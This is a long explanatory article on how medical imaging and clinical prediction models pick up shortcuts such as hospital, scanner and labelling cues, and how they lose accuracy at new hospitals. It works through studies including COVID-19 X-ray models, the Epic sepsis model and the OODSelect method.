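When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, and the models did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates moved apart, results improved at the training hospitals and tended to get worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

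Labelling also explained part of the original gap in pneumonia rates. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. A model that recognised the hospital could therefore have been predicting how readily its X-rays were labelled positive, as well as how sick its patients were.

### COVID-19 patients from one source, everyone else from another

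Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of people with COVID-19 were public, so developers took them from wherever they could. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed a typical training set. The 408 positive images came from a collection that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from CXR-14, the large NIH collection used in the chest-drain study.

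In a dataset like this, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, like a scanner mark that appears on every sick patient's image and no one else's. Janizek explains in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a system can then learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. The usual corrections do not work, because they need at least some sick and healthy patients from the same source.

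DeGrave and colleagues found that their models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They then trained new models on the Spanish images, which seemed safer because the positive and negative cases came from one region and one research team. These models also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the other one. The negative images had come from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times, and the models apparently relied on the resulting differences between the images.

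The team tested some other possible explanations. To check whether large networks were especially prone to shortcuts, they tried much simpler models, which had the same problem. The task might also have differed, because images in publications tend to show obvious disease, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test can have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

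They also altered the images directly. They swapped the left and right markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by nearly 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in an uninfected patient's image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-positive images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

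The models may still have detected some disease, because the X-rays contained genuine signs of it alongside easier cues. When the team trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, the network clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, and also changed the markers and the edges of the image.

As with the measuring crosses, an external test can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share, and that may have happened here. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in images from new hospitals. Any of these cues could have contributed to the accuracy that the networks kept on the external test.

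The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This goes a little beyond what they measured. They showed that their models used positioning and that this cue carried over to the new hospitals, but they did not show how much of the remaining performance it explained.

More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* presents a set of networks that each detect one kind of irrelevant difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone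 has thought to look for.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model of this kind, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

### Beer, refried beans and marks on the skin

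It is hard to tell how much of a pneumonia model's score comes from shortcuts, because the X-rays also show pneumonia. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided this problem by choosing a task with no plausible medical answer. They trained small, standard networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a large American arthritis study, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

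These scores are modest but too high to be chance, and the researchers call the exercise a "parlour trick" (quoted in Medical Independent, 2025). The models were picking up things like the X-ray equipment and the clinic where the patient was treated, which were associated with diet. Some of these associations may reflect real facts about people. If men at a certain clinic drink more beer, for instance, an X-ray that reveals the patient's sex and clinic can help predict whether he drinks beer, even though it provides no evidence of what beer does to knees.

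Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove the cues were only marginally successful. A network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, and when the researchers stopped it from using one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored. Hill concludes that researchers who claim to have found a new pattern in medical images need much stronger proof than a good score. If a paper reported an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting heart disease from knee X-rays, many readers would probably believe that the knees contained signs of heart disease.

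A model that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs can rely on cues outside the lesion itself. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Winkler and colleagues of a model that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Nauta and colleagues (2022) studied coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions. If patches appear mainly beside harmless moles, a model may learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless, and could then miss a melanoma with a patch beside it.

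D'Amour and colleagues point out that the ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that is not in the photograph, such as how a lesion feels or how fast it has grown. The most accurate possible model for the training data would therefore have to use the ink. More data of the same kind and better training would only make the model use the ink more effectively.

### Equal scores for different reasons

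In other cases, the training data favour neither the shortcut nor the true sign. Suppose the scanner mark appeared on the scans of 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones, making it as accurate as the true sign. One model could rely on the mark and another on the sign, and both would score 85% at the training hospital, so the developers would have no reason to prefer either. At a hospital where the mark appeared at random, the first model would fall to 50% and the second would still score 85%.

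D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training may determine which of these models the developers get.

To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained the same model several times, changing only those random numbers, and compared the copies on unusual data. If a shift makes every copy worse by the same amount, the data are probably the cause. If some copies get worse than others, training has not fully determined how the model handles such data.

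In one study, researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera had fewer test images (287 against 3,712), but this could not easily explain all of the extra variation. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on all the familiar cameras, but their calibration differed considerably on the new one.

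The evidence from a skin model was weaker. The accuracy of ten copies of the model varied more within some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than chance for only one type, which had 798 images. The researchers describe the result as exploratory.

Their most detailed medical experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests. Most patients have a routine test in the morning, but staff order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. The timing of a test can therefore reveal the staff's suspicions, as test orders may have done for the sepsis software.

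The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three network designs and five random starts for each. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of performance. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the kidneys. Performance fell, and the scores spread out. Two versions that differed only in their random start changed their decisions for mostly different patients.

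These results mean that a good test score applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a company retrains its product with the same code and data and gets the same average score, it still cannot assume that the new version relies on the same features. The results do not show that a retrained model is likely to fail badly, because the retinal study tested only one new camera and the kidney study used artificial changes to the records.

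In a preliminary experiment in the kidney study, a model that never received the time of day performed just as well on the ordinary test set. Developers could therefore remove at least this cue without losing accuracy.

### Patterns too fine for a person to see

Removing a cue can make a model less accurate. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied patterns that help a model predict the diagnosis but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. A person would not recognise these patterns as features, and the researchers needed an experiment to show that models use them.

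The researchers first trained an ordinary model. They then took each training image that it classified correctly, picked a class at random, and altered the image until the model assigned it to that class. No pixel could change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels. For example, the model might now classify an X-ray of healthy lungs as pneumonia, though a radiologist would still see healthy lungs. The researchers labelled each altered image with its randomly chosen class, which would be "pneumonia" for this X-ray, and trained a new model only on these images.

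To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels. A model that learned only from visible anatomy should do no better than guessing when tested on unaltered images with the correct labels. But the new model scored 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%, and 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. (These figures average the accuracy in each class, so common classes do not dominate.) The invisible patterns must carry real information about the label.

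The researchers also trained models to give the same answer when an image changed very slightly, which discourages the models from using such patterns. They then compared these models with ordinary ones on clean images and on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and contrast changes.

| Task and training | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
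| Tissue slides, fragile patterns discouraged | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, fragile patterns discouraged | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across all five tasks, models that gave up the fragile patterns scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower on clean images. In most tasks they scored 8 to 33 points higher on degraded images, though chest X-rays were an exception. The loss on clean images resembles the original version of the scanner example, in which a model that gives up the mark falls from 95% to 85% at home. The kidney model's use of the time of day was closer to the second version, in which the true sign works just as well as the mark.

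The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the degradation was artificial, so the size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain. Mouton and colleagues also note that training on blurred and noisy images might narrow the gap.

Whether a feature is a sign of disease is a separate question from whether it stays visible when the image changes. Some of these patterns may not be shortcuts at all, but real effects of disease on the fine texture of tissue, which a blurred image no longer shows. A model that relied on them would be using a sound medical sign and would still be brittle. A chest drain, by contrast, is easy to see in almost any image but has nothing to do with whether an untreated lung has collapsed.

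### Shortcuts inside MedCLIP

*SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in a foundation model can pass to the products built on it. In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for shortcuts inside one such model, MedCLIP, which had learned from both X-rays and medical text (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*).

MedCLIP processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The researchers left these layers unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at different depths. They trained each probe to make a diagnosis from the numbers at its own layer. If the probes' confidence suddenly rises at a certain depth, useful information has probably become available there.

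Boland and colleagues had earlier planted artificial shortcuts in training images. Image-wide noise affected a network's confidence in its early layers, while a red square in one place affected it in later layers. Pedersen and colleagues expected a chest drain to behave like the square and the subtle noise of a particular scanner to behave like the image-wide noise.

For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 stages and then rose. This fits the prediction for drains, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut because confidence also rose for collapsed lungs without drains. A model that had learned to recognise the collapse itself might show the same pattern. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the model made more confident predictions for those with drains than for those without. The final AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without,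 a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an earlier model trained on the same collection.

In a Spanish collection of images, the model's confidence about collapsed lungs rose early, as the researchers had expected if it was using a scanner shortcut. But only four test images from one of the two scanner makes showed a collapsed lung. Scanners of that make also printed an "R" in the corner of their images, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the cue was the letter, the noise or neither.

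Some labels were also wrong. An automatic system had labelled which of the NIH patients without a collapsed lung had drains. The researchers looked at five of these images and found drains in three that the system had labelled as having none. The Spanish collection included an X-ray of a skull with labels for lung disease. The study makes a reasonable case that a large modern model with a good AUROC can still contain shortcuts, and it found poor calibration on all three tasks. It does not establish which shortcuts MedCLIP uses or how many patients they would affect.

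### When is a non-medical cue a fault?

A model can reasonably use some features that are not signs of the disease, as doctors do all the time. A good doctor, for example, considers a patient's age when judging what a shadow on the lung is likely to be. If a model works out from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises the risk accordingly, the shortcut "is not wrong per se", DeGrave told the Allen School. But the doctor doesn't know that the model has already accounted for age. A doctor who believes the result reflects only the lungs may adjust it for the patient's age, and so count age twice.

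Ignoring a reliable cue also leads to missed diagnoses. At the hospital with the two scanners, a model that uses the mark misses 5 of every 100 sick patients, and a model that uses only the true sign misses 15. If nothing at the hospital ever changed, the mark would be the better choice. But the hospital might replace its scanners, after which marks would appear at random. Judged on average accuracy alone, the mark is still the better choice as long as the chance of replacement is below about 22%.

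I would not want a hospital to rely on that calculation, however, and neither would most doctors.

Average accuracy is a poor guide here because the extra errors would all begin on the day the new scanners arrived. From then on, the model would miss half of the sick patients, yet its confidence scores would be as high as before.

A cue can also be reliable across hospitals but of little use. Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia model might learn to give higher scores to X-rays from portable scanners, which hospitals often use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. This could work in almost any hospital, so an external test might not reveal a problem. But it would add little, because the staff who brought the scanner to the bedside already know that the patient is very ill.

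Whether a cue will last depends mostly on the hospital. D'Amour and colleagues say that the kidney model's use of blood-test timing may or may not cause problems, depending on how stable the timing is where hospitals use the model. Things like night staffing and ward rounds affect the timing, and the people who run a ward can often say whether those are about to change. But they will only think to mention a change if they know that the model relies on when tests are done.

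## What happens when a model moves to a new hospital?

A new hospital can differ from the old one in its scanners, its patients, the timing of its blood tests and the way its doctors record a diagnosis. A model that moves there is exposed to all these differences at once. In external validation, some models lose much of their accuracy and others hardly any.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

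*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of programs that diagnose disease from medical images. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, 70 (81%) did worse on outside data than on data from their own source. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 42 lost at least 0.05 and 21 lost at least 0.10. If a model's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, it ranks one in five pairs of sick and healthy patients in the wrong order, instead of one in ten.

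By chance alone, about half the algorithms would have done better on the outside tests, so the losses are mostly real. Their size is harder to establish. The outside test sets tended to be small, and the studies differed too much for Yu and colleagues to pool them. Developers may also be less willing to publish an outside test that went badly, in which case the true losses are larger than the published ones. But repeated use of one test set may have inflated the results at the home hospital, and part of the drop would then have appeared even with new patients there.

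The researchers also looked for study features associated with larger losses in performance and found none, so a hospital can't use their review to predict which kinds of algorithm will perform poorly at a new site.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of work from 2015 to 2019, found a modest average performance loss of 6% across 77 studies with external tests. But individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, so a hospital buying one model can't rely on the average to predict how that model will perform.

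*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review of programs that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, found an average sensitivity of 0.92 in 20 studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in nine studies with external validation. Although the averages were close, the prediction interval for the external studies, which is the range where the sensitivity in one further study would probably fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. At the next hospital, a program might catch nearly every patient with lupus or only a third of them. Part of the interval's width comes from having only nine studies, and those studies tested different programs, so the move to a new hospital can't account for all of the spread.

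Some models perform almost as well at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six models for CT and MRI scans and found a median drop in AUROC of about 0.03. The AUROC of a model that tells COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90. The accuracy of another, which classifies possible cancer in the bones, fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Models developed with data from several hospitals tended to lose less, though six models are too few to confirm the pattern. The review contains at least one obvious error (it lists a model for scans of the upper throat under prostate cancer), so its figures need some caution.

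The worst result among the six came from a model that detects neck fractures. In a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity (the share of fractures it caught) was 86%, about the same as before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. For every 100 patients without a fracture, it now raised 30 false alarms instead of six, an increase that checking sensitivity alone would not have revealed.

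### Are the new patients harder for doctors too?

A model may be less accurate at a new hospital because the patients there are harder for anyone to diagnose, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is brittle. Comparing it with doctors on the same cases can help show whether harder cases explain the drop.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of AI models that had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. It compared the models' accuracy with that of clinicians, and split the results by whether the patients came from the country or city where the developers built the model.

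| Where the patients came from | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The place of development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Somewhere else | 74.1% | 76.3% |

Where they were developed, the models were almost six points more accurate than the clinicians. Elsewhere they were about two points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = .45). The models' accuracy was nearly nine points lower elsewhere, while the clinicians' was only one point lower. This suggests that the new patients were not much harder to assess in general, and that the models had a problem the clinicians did not share.

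The two rows come from different studies, though, with different models, diseases and doctors, so the nine-point difference does not measure how much any one model's performance fell when it moved. It would be fairer to test the same models in both places, with clinicians reading both sets of cases.

Chen and colleagues also report that in groups the studies seldom covered, the models no longer beat clinicians but were not significantly worse either. They take this as a sign that the models could be useful where doctors are scarce. The evidence for that is thin. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. Only about eight studies came from those countries, so a gap of more than five points could be real and still fail a significance test. No study came from a low-income country.

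### The Epic sepsis score

The best-known model to fail in a new hospital is the Epic Sepsis Model, which produced the coin-toss result described earlier. Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), but still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.

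These counts imply that the model caught 843 cases and that about one alert in eight was correct. Picking 18% of the patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught 33%, did better than chance, but not by much. Its alerts also often came late. Wong and colleagues found that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics.

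The move to Michigan does not explain the whole gap between the developer's figures and these, because the two sides also defined sepsis differently. A model can score well against one definition and poorly against another on the same patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise.

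In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) cite outside tests of the same product at other hospitals, where AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which each health system can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The old version had done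 poorly in that test. The new one therefore seems to give doctors information they do not already have.

All four health systems had adjusted the model before they switched it on, so their results don't show how well it works at a new site without adjustment. Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted version at three hospitals in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the other four systems. One health system is not much evidence, but the model seems to have transferred reasonably well.

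In the Boston study, the model's AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62 when the researchers evaluated the same data differently. To get 0.86, they compared each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began with every other patient's highest score at any time in the hospital. Studies of sepsis models often use a similar method. But ward staff don't know when sepsis will begin, and they have to respond to each alert as it comes. The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Of the patients the model flagged at some point, 14.5% developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were right. Before concluding that a model works better in one hospital than in another, readers can check whether both studies measured performance the same way.

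By August 2025, 95 organisations were running the new version in 731 hospitals. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version, four years after the Michigan study.

### A threshold that no longer fits

A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still miss many more patients. Suppose a hospital treats any score above 0.5 as positive. The model moves to a hospital whose scanner produces slightly darker images, which lowers every patient's score by 0.2.

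| | Scores of five sick patients | Scores of five healthy patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.92 | 80% | 80% |
| New hospital | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.92 | 40% | 100% |

The scores rank the patients in the same order at both hospitals, so the AUROC is the same. But at the old threshold, the model now misses three of the five sick patients instead of one. The section on opacity describes a model whose sensitivity for edema, a build-up of fluid, fell from 0.424 to 0.008 while its ranking of patients stayed intact.

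A hospital that notices this kind of failure can easily fix it by changing the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 brings sensitivity and specificity back to 80%. But to notice the failure, the hospital needs some local patients whose diagnoses it knows. The failure also doesn't show up in AUROC, so a review that compares only AUROCs may understate how much worse the model would perform if hospitals kept the developer's threshold.

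The right alert threshold for the new Epic model differs widely between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, while Emory would have had more alerts than it needed with Michigan's. Some of the difference is probably because each system had its own adjusted version of the model, but a hospital that took its threshold from another hospital's published study would still have had the wrong one.

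A new threshold would not have fixed the model for neck fractures. Its false alarms rose fivefold, but it caught almost no extra fractures. If all its scores had simply risen, it would have caught more fractures too, so it had probably become worse at telling patients with fractures from those without.

### Rarer disease and more false alarms

As in the earlier example with ovarian tumours, false alarms make up a larger share of the total where the disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence *p* as follows:

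positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | Specialist hospital (20% have the disease) | General hospital (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
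| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

At the general hospital, about five alarms in six are false, although the model is no worse at judging either sick or healthy patients.

Something like this happened with the sepsis model. It separated patients with and without sepsis best at MetroHealth, where it correctly cleared 96% of those without sepsis at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. In Oregon it cleared only 88%. Yet a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis at MetroHealth (20%) than in Oregon (26%), because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon (6.4% against 1.8%). If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had still caught 60% of cases and cleared 96% of the other patients, about half of its flags would have been correct.

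It would be unfair to call a model brittle for this reason alone, because the same arithmetic applies to a doctor who leaves a cancer centre for a general practice. But the doctor knows that most lumps in general practice are harmless and will usually be slower to suspect cancer, whereas a model with a fixed threshold will keep flagging patients as before. In practice, the two hospitals' patients would also differ in how advanced their disease was, so sensitivity and specificity would probably change too.

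### Does the best model at home stay the best away?

A hospital with no test results of its own might choose the model that was most accurate where it was developed. On average, this is a good choice. When researchers train many models on the same data and test them in a new place, the models that were more accurate at the original site are usually more accurate at the new one too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the points lie close to a rising line when each model's accuracy at the new site is plotted against its accuracy at the original one.

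Models that do better at their training hospitals usually do better at new hospitals too, and many researchers have taken this as reassuring evidence that shortcuts can't matter much in practice. In the pneumonia experiments by Zech and colleagues, the models that could gain most from recognising the hospital did best at the training hospitals and tended to do worst in Indiana. If shortcuts like that were common, the researchers argue, better performance at the training hospitals would usually go with worse performance elsewhere.

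Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argue that accuracy at the new hospital is an average, so the rising line may hide a large group of patients for whom the line falls. An invented example with three models and ten patients at a new hospital shows how.

| Model | Accuracy at home | Six ordinary patients | Four other patients | All ten patients |
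|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 right | 3 right | 50% |
| B | 80% | 4 right | 2 right | 60% |
| C | 90% | 6 right | 1 right | 70% |

Over all ten patients, the ranking is the same as at home, with C best and A worst. Among the four patients in the fourth column, it is reversed. Perhaps C was more accurate at home because it used a shortcut that works for the six ordinary patients but fails on the other four. A hospital that looked only at the last column would have no reason to suspect such a shortcut.

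### How OODSelect searches for the reversal

The four patients in the example have their own column, but in real data nobody knows who such patients are. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore built a method called OODSelect (OOD stands for out-of-distribution) to search for them.

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each patient's image at the new hospital. A cell contains 1 if the model classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not. For any selection of images, a model's away accuracy is the average of its cells in those columns. Its home accuracy stays the same whichever images are selected.

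The researchers then measure how home and away accuracy are related across the models. They first stretch the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, then compute the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 if there is no straight-line trend. In the invented example, the correlation between the raw, unstretched accuracies is 1 for all ten patients and −1 for the group of four.

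OODSelect looks for the selection of images with the lowest correlation. Even a few hundred images allow too many selections to try one by one, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, much as training adjusts the numbers inside a model. It raises the weights of images that weaker models tend to get right and stronger ones get wrong, and lowers the weights of images with the opposite pattern. By the end, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and the images with high weights form the selection.

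Left to itself, the search might settle on a handful of odd images, which would be of little interest. The researchers therefore decide in advance how many images they want, *S*, and add a penalty for missing that number. The quantity that the search makes as small as possible is:

correlation between home and away accuracy + λ × (*S* − sum of the weights)²

λ sets how strict the penalty is. If *S* is 4 and the weights add up to 4, there is no penalty. If they add up to 2, the penalty is 4λ. By repeating the search with increasing values of *S*, the researchers can find how big a selection can get before the reversal disappears.

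### Chest X-rays and tissue slides

For their main medical test, the researchers trained 1,800 models to detect any abnormality in a chest X-ray. The models varied in their design, their settings and whether they had first been trained on other images. The training X-rays came from four public collections. A fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, represented the new hospital and provided 71,433 X-rays for the test.

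Over all of these X-rays, home and away accuracy had a correlation of about 0.86, the usual upward trend. The search then found a selection of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, for which a graph in the paper shows a correlation of −0.60. The paper's full list of results gives a weaker correlation, −0.46, for a selection of the same size. The list gives firmer evidence of a negative correlation for slightly smaller selections.

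| X-rays selected | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is, so the trend can fall in three quarters of the X-rays and still rise in the whole collection. Suppose that, on the 55,000 selected X-rays, the model that did best at its home hospital is two points less accurate than the model that did worst there, and that it is 30 points more accurate on the rest. It would then be about five points more accurate over the whole collection. A strongly negative correlation could therefore go with a very small loss of accuracy for the patients concerned.

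A selection of 55,000 X-rays can contain many images that all the models classify correctly, and these make the group larger without changing the correlation. If ten patients whom models A, B and C all classify correctly joined the four in the invented example, the models would get 13, 12 and 11 of the 14 right, and the correlation would still be −1. The finding is a trend across models in their average accuracy on a group. It does not show that the best model at home is the worst choice for each patient in the group, or even for most of them. In the example, model C is still right about one of the original four, and that may be a patient whom model A gets wrong.

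The researchers also had 944 models sort lymph node tissue slides into tumour and normal, then tested them on images from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. At one hospital, the correlation was 0.99 over all 129,838 images but −0.54 in a selection of 35,000. At the other, it was 0.80 over 146,722 images and −0.62 in a selection of 60,000.

The second of these reversals is doubtful. A few models with extreme results can strongly affect a Pearson correlation, so the researchers also calculated the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' rank order. For the 60,000 images it was 0.28, so models that ranked higher at the original hospital still tended to rank higher at the new one. For the 35,000 images at the other hospital it was −0.28, and for a smaller selection of 20,000 it was −0.80. The X-ray correlations also stayed negative, at −0.87 for 50,000 images and −0.32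 for 55,000. The reversal is thus well supported for the X-rays and one hospital's slides, but only weakly for the other hospital's slides.

### Did the search build in its own result?

An obvious objection is that the researchers searched 71,433 images for ones that reverse the trend, so it is not surprising that they found some. Long searches for hidden subgroups raise the same worry.

The researchers guarded against this by splitting the models into three groups. They used 60% to choose the images, 20% to tune the search, and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations. For the X-rays, that last group had about 360 models. If the selection had only picked up accidental patterns in the first group, the trend should have returned to normal in the last group, but it stayed reversed. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models in the final test had a different basic design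 from those used to choose the images.

The random selections in the table above have correlations close to that of the full collection, which suggests that a smaller set of X-rays doesn't behave oddly just because it is smaller. The method also fails to find large reversals in some data. In a collection of sketches of everyday things, it could reverse the trend in only about 6% of the images, where the correlation only just reached the researchers' cut-off of −0.3.

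To test whether OODSelect had just picked out difficult or badly labelled images, the paper also measures the correlation on the X-rays that models misclassify most often. It describes this correlation as near zero. That holds for small selections, presumably because almost every model gets all of those images wrong, leaving no variation to correlate, but at 55,000 images the correlation is 0.84. Neither figure resembles what OODSelect found, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

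These checks all use new models on the same X-rays. They show that other models trained on the same four collections share the problem, but they do not show that the next 10,000 patients at the hospital will include a similar group. To show that, someone would have to work out what the selected patients have in common and then test the models on new patients like them. The researchers began by comparing the selected patients with the full collection. Certain diseases of the lining of the lungs were somewhat more common among the selected patients (68% against 61%, by the paper's count), and the two groups also differed in sex, race, and the share of patients with tubes and other support devices. These differences are real but too small to define the group. For the tissue slides, there were few records to compare.

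The reversal did not appear in general models that link images and text and that the researchers had not trained on any of these X-rays. Across those models, the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of X-rays may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar if the models had already seen the public collections. The result does fit the idea that the reversal comes from something the other models learned from the four training collections.

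### Could the hospitals have labelled their X-rays differently?

The stronger models could have learned a labelling habit rather than a medical shortcut. For example, the training hospitals might record an old, healed scar on the lung as "no finding", while the new hospital records it as a finding. The models that best learned the training labels will label such patients "no finding" at the new hospital, and the researchers will count this as an error. Weaker models will match the new hospital's labels more often. Accuracy at the new hospital would then fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose, even though the stronger models had read the X-rays as the training hospitals would have.

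This is a real possibility because the four training collections and the new one used different labelling rules. Mount Sinai's generous pneumonia labels in the study by Zech and colleagues show how far hospitals can differ.

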